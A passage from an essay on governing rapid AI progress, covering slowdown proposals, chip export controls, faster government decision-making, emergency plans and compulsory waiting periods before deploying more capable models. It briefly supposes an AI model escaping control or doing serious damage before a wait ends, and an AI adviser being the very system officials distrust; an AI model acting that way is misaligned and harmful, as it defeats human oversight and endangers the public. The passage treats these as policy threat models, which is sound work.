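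The actual loss would probably be smaller, since a company could keep working during the wait. Still, the risk of that loss explains why Amodei combined slowing down with measures against China's AI industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft. These measures might preserve the lead, but they may also make China less willing to join an agreement.

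Amodei said some kinds of coordination between American companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they negotiate one, and to be able to pause particular research projects in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

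Some critics think slowing down doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would avoid having to decide when each wait should end. But it would make the problem with rivals worse, because a country that obeyed it alone would have to stay behind indefinitely.

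### Faster governments and emergency plans

Governments could also react faster. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technological progress of 1925–2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be as if they had lived through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

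Some government delays come from required waiting periods rather than from how fast people think. American regulators held an important meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the agency had to give 15 days' public notice. Officials could decide now which waiting periods to shorten in an emergency. But notice periods also give outsiders a chance to object, so removing them permanently would make it easier for a government to abuse its power.

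MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove needless obstacles to using advanced AI, and to test AI tools for advice, negotiation and decisions before they need them. An official could ask an AI to summarise ten thousand pages of test results overnight, or to draft an order and list the likely objections. These tools would do less to speed up agreement, since legislators who want different things will still disagree after reading a good summary. Relying on an AI's advice could also be dangerous if it was the system officials were worried about, or came from the company they were investigating. Governments would want to consult several unrelated systems and keep staff who could work without any of them.

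MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving most of these problems for superhuman AI to solve, because some will arrive before such an AI is available or trustworthy, and some solutions will no longer be possible by then. For example, countries may be willing to agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader would have much less reason to sign.

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears. They want emergency plans for mass job losses, international conflict and loss of control over AI, as well as war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Punto Informatico mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by their agents.

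Plans and exercises are not enough. Between January and August 2019, American officials rehearsed a response to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, revealed shortages of medical equipment and confusion about who was in charge. The government had not fixed these problems when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Taiwan did better because its command centre already had the legal power to act.

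### What could still help in a takeoff of weeks

In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, gradual release would help little, because people could not learn from one model before the next appeared. Most adaptation buffers would end before anyone had finished building defences, and legislators would have no time to pass a law.

A trigger that was already in force could help a lot. The quickest response estimated from past cases took 57 days, including 46 days to reach agreement. If officials had already agreed on what evidence would trigger action and what order they would then issue, and needed only a day to confirm that the evidence was real, the total would fall to 12 days. They could then stop a four-week takeoff with about two weeks left, provided that the action still worked. A one-week takeoff would still be too fast.

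Evaluators already working inside a company might shorten the nine days the developer needs to recognise what its system is doing, especially if they could contact the responsible official directly. Running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, as Chan and colleagues suggest, could also help, because it protects people before anyone notices a problem.

A compulsory wait does not depend on anyone recognising the danger either, because it applies to every much more capable model. A 60-day wait is slightly longer than the 57-day response, so even officials who had agreed on nothing beforehand might decide what to do before the company could use the model to build its successor. A 14-day wait would be long enough only if they had already agreed on a trigger. Either wait would fail if the model escaped or did serious damage before it ended.

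In early December 2026, the closest thing to such a rule was Anthropic's 14-day trial, which the company can end whenever it likes.
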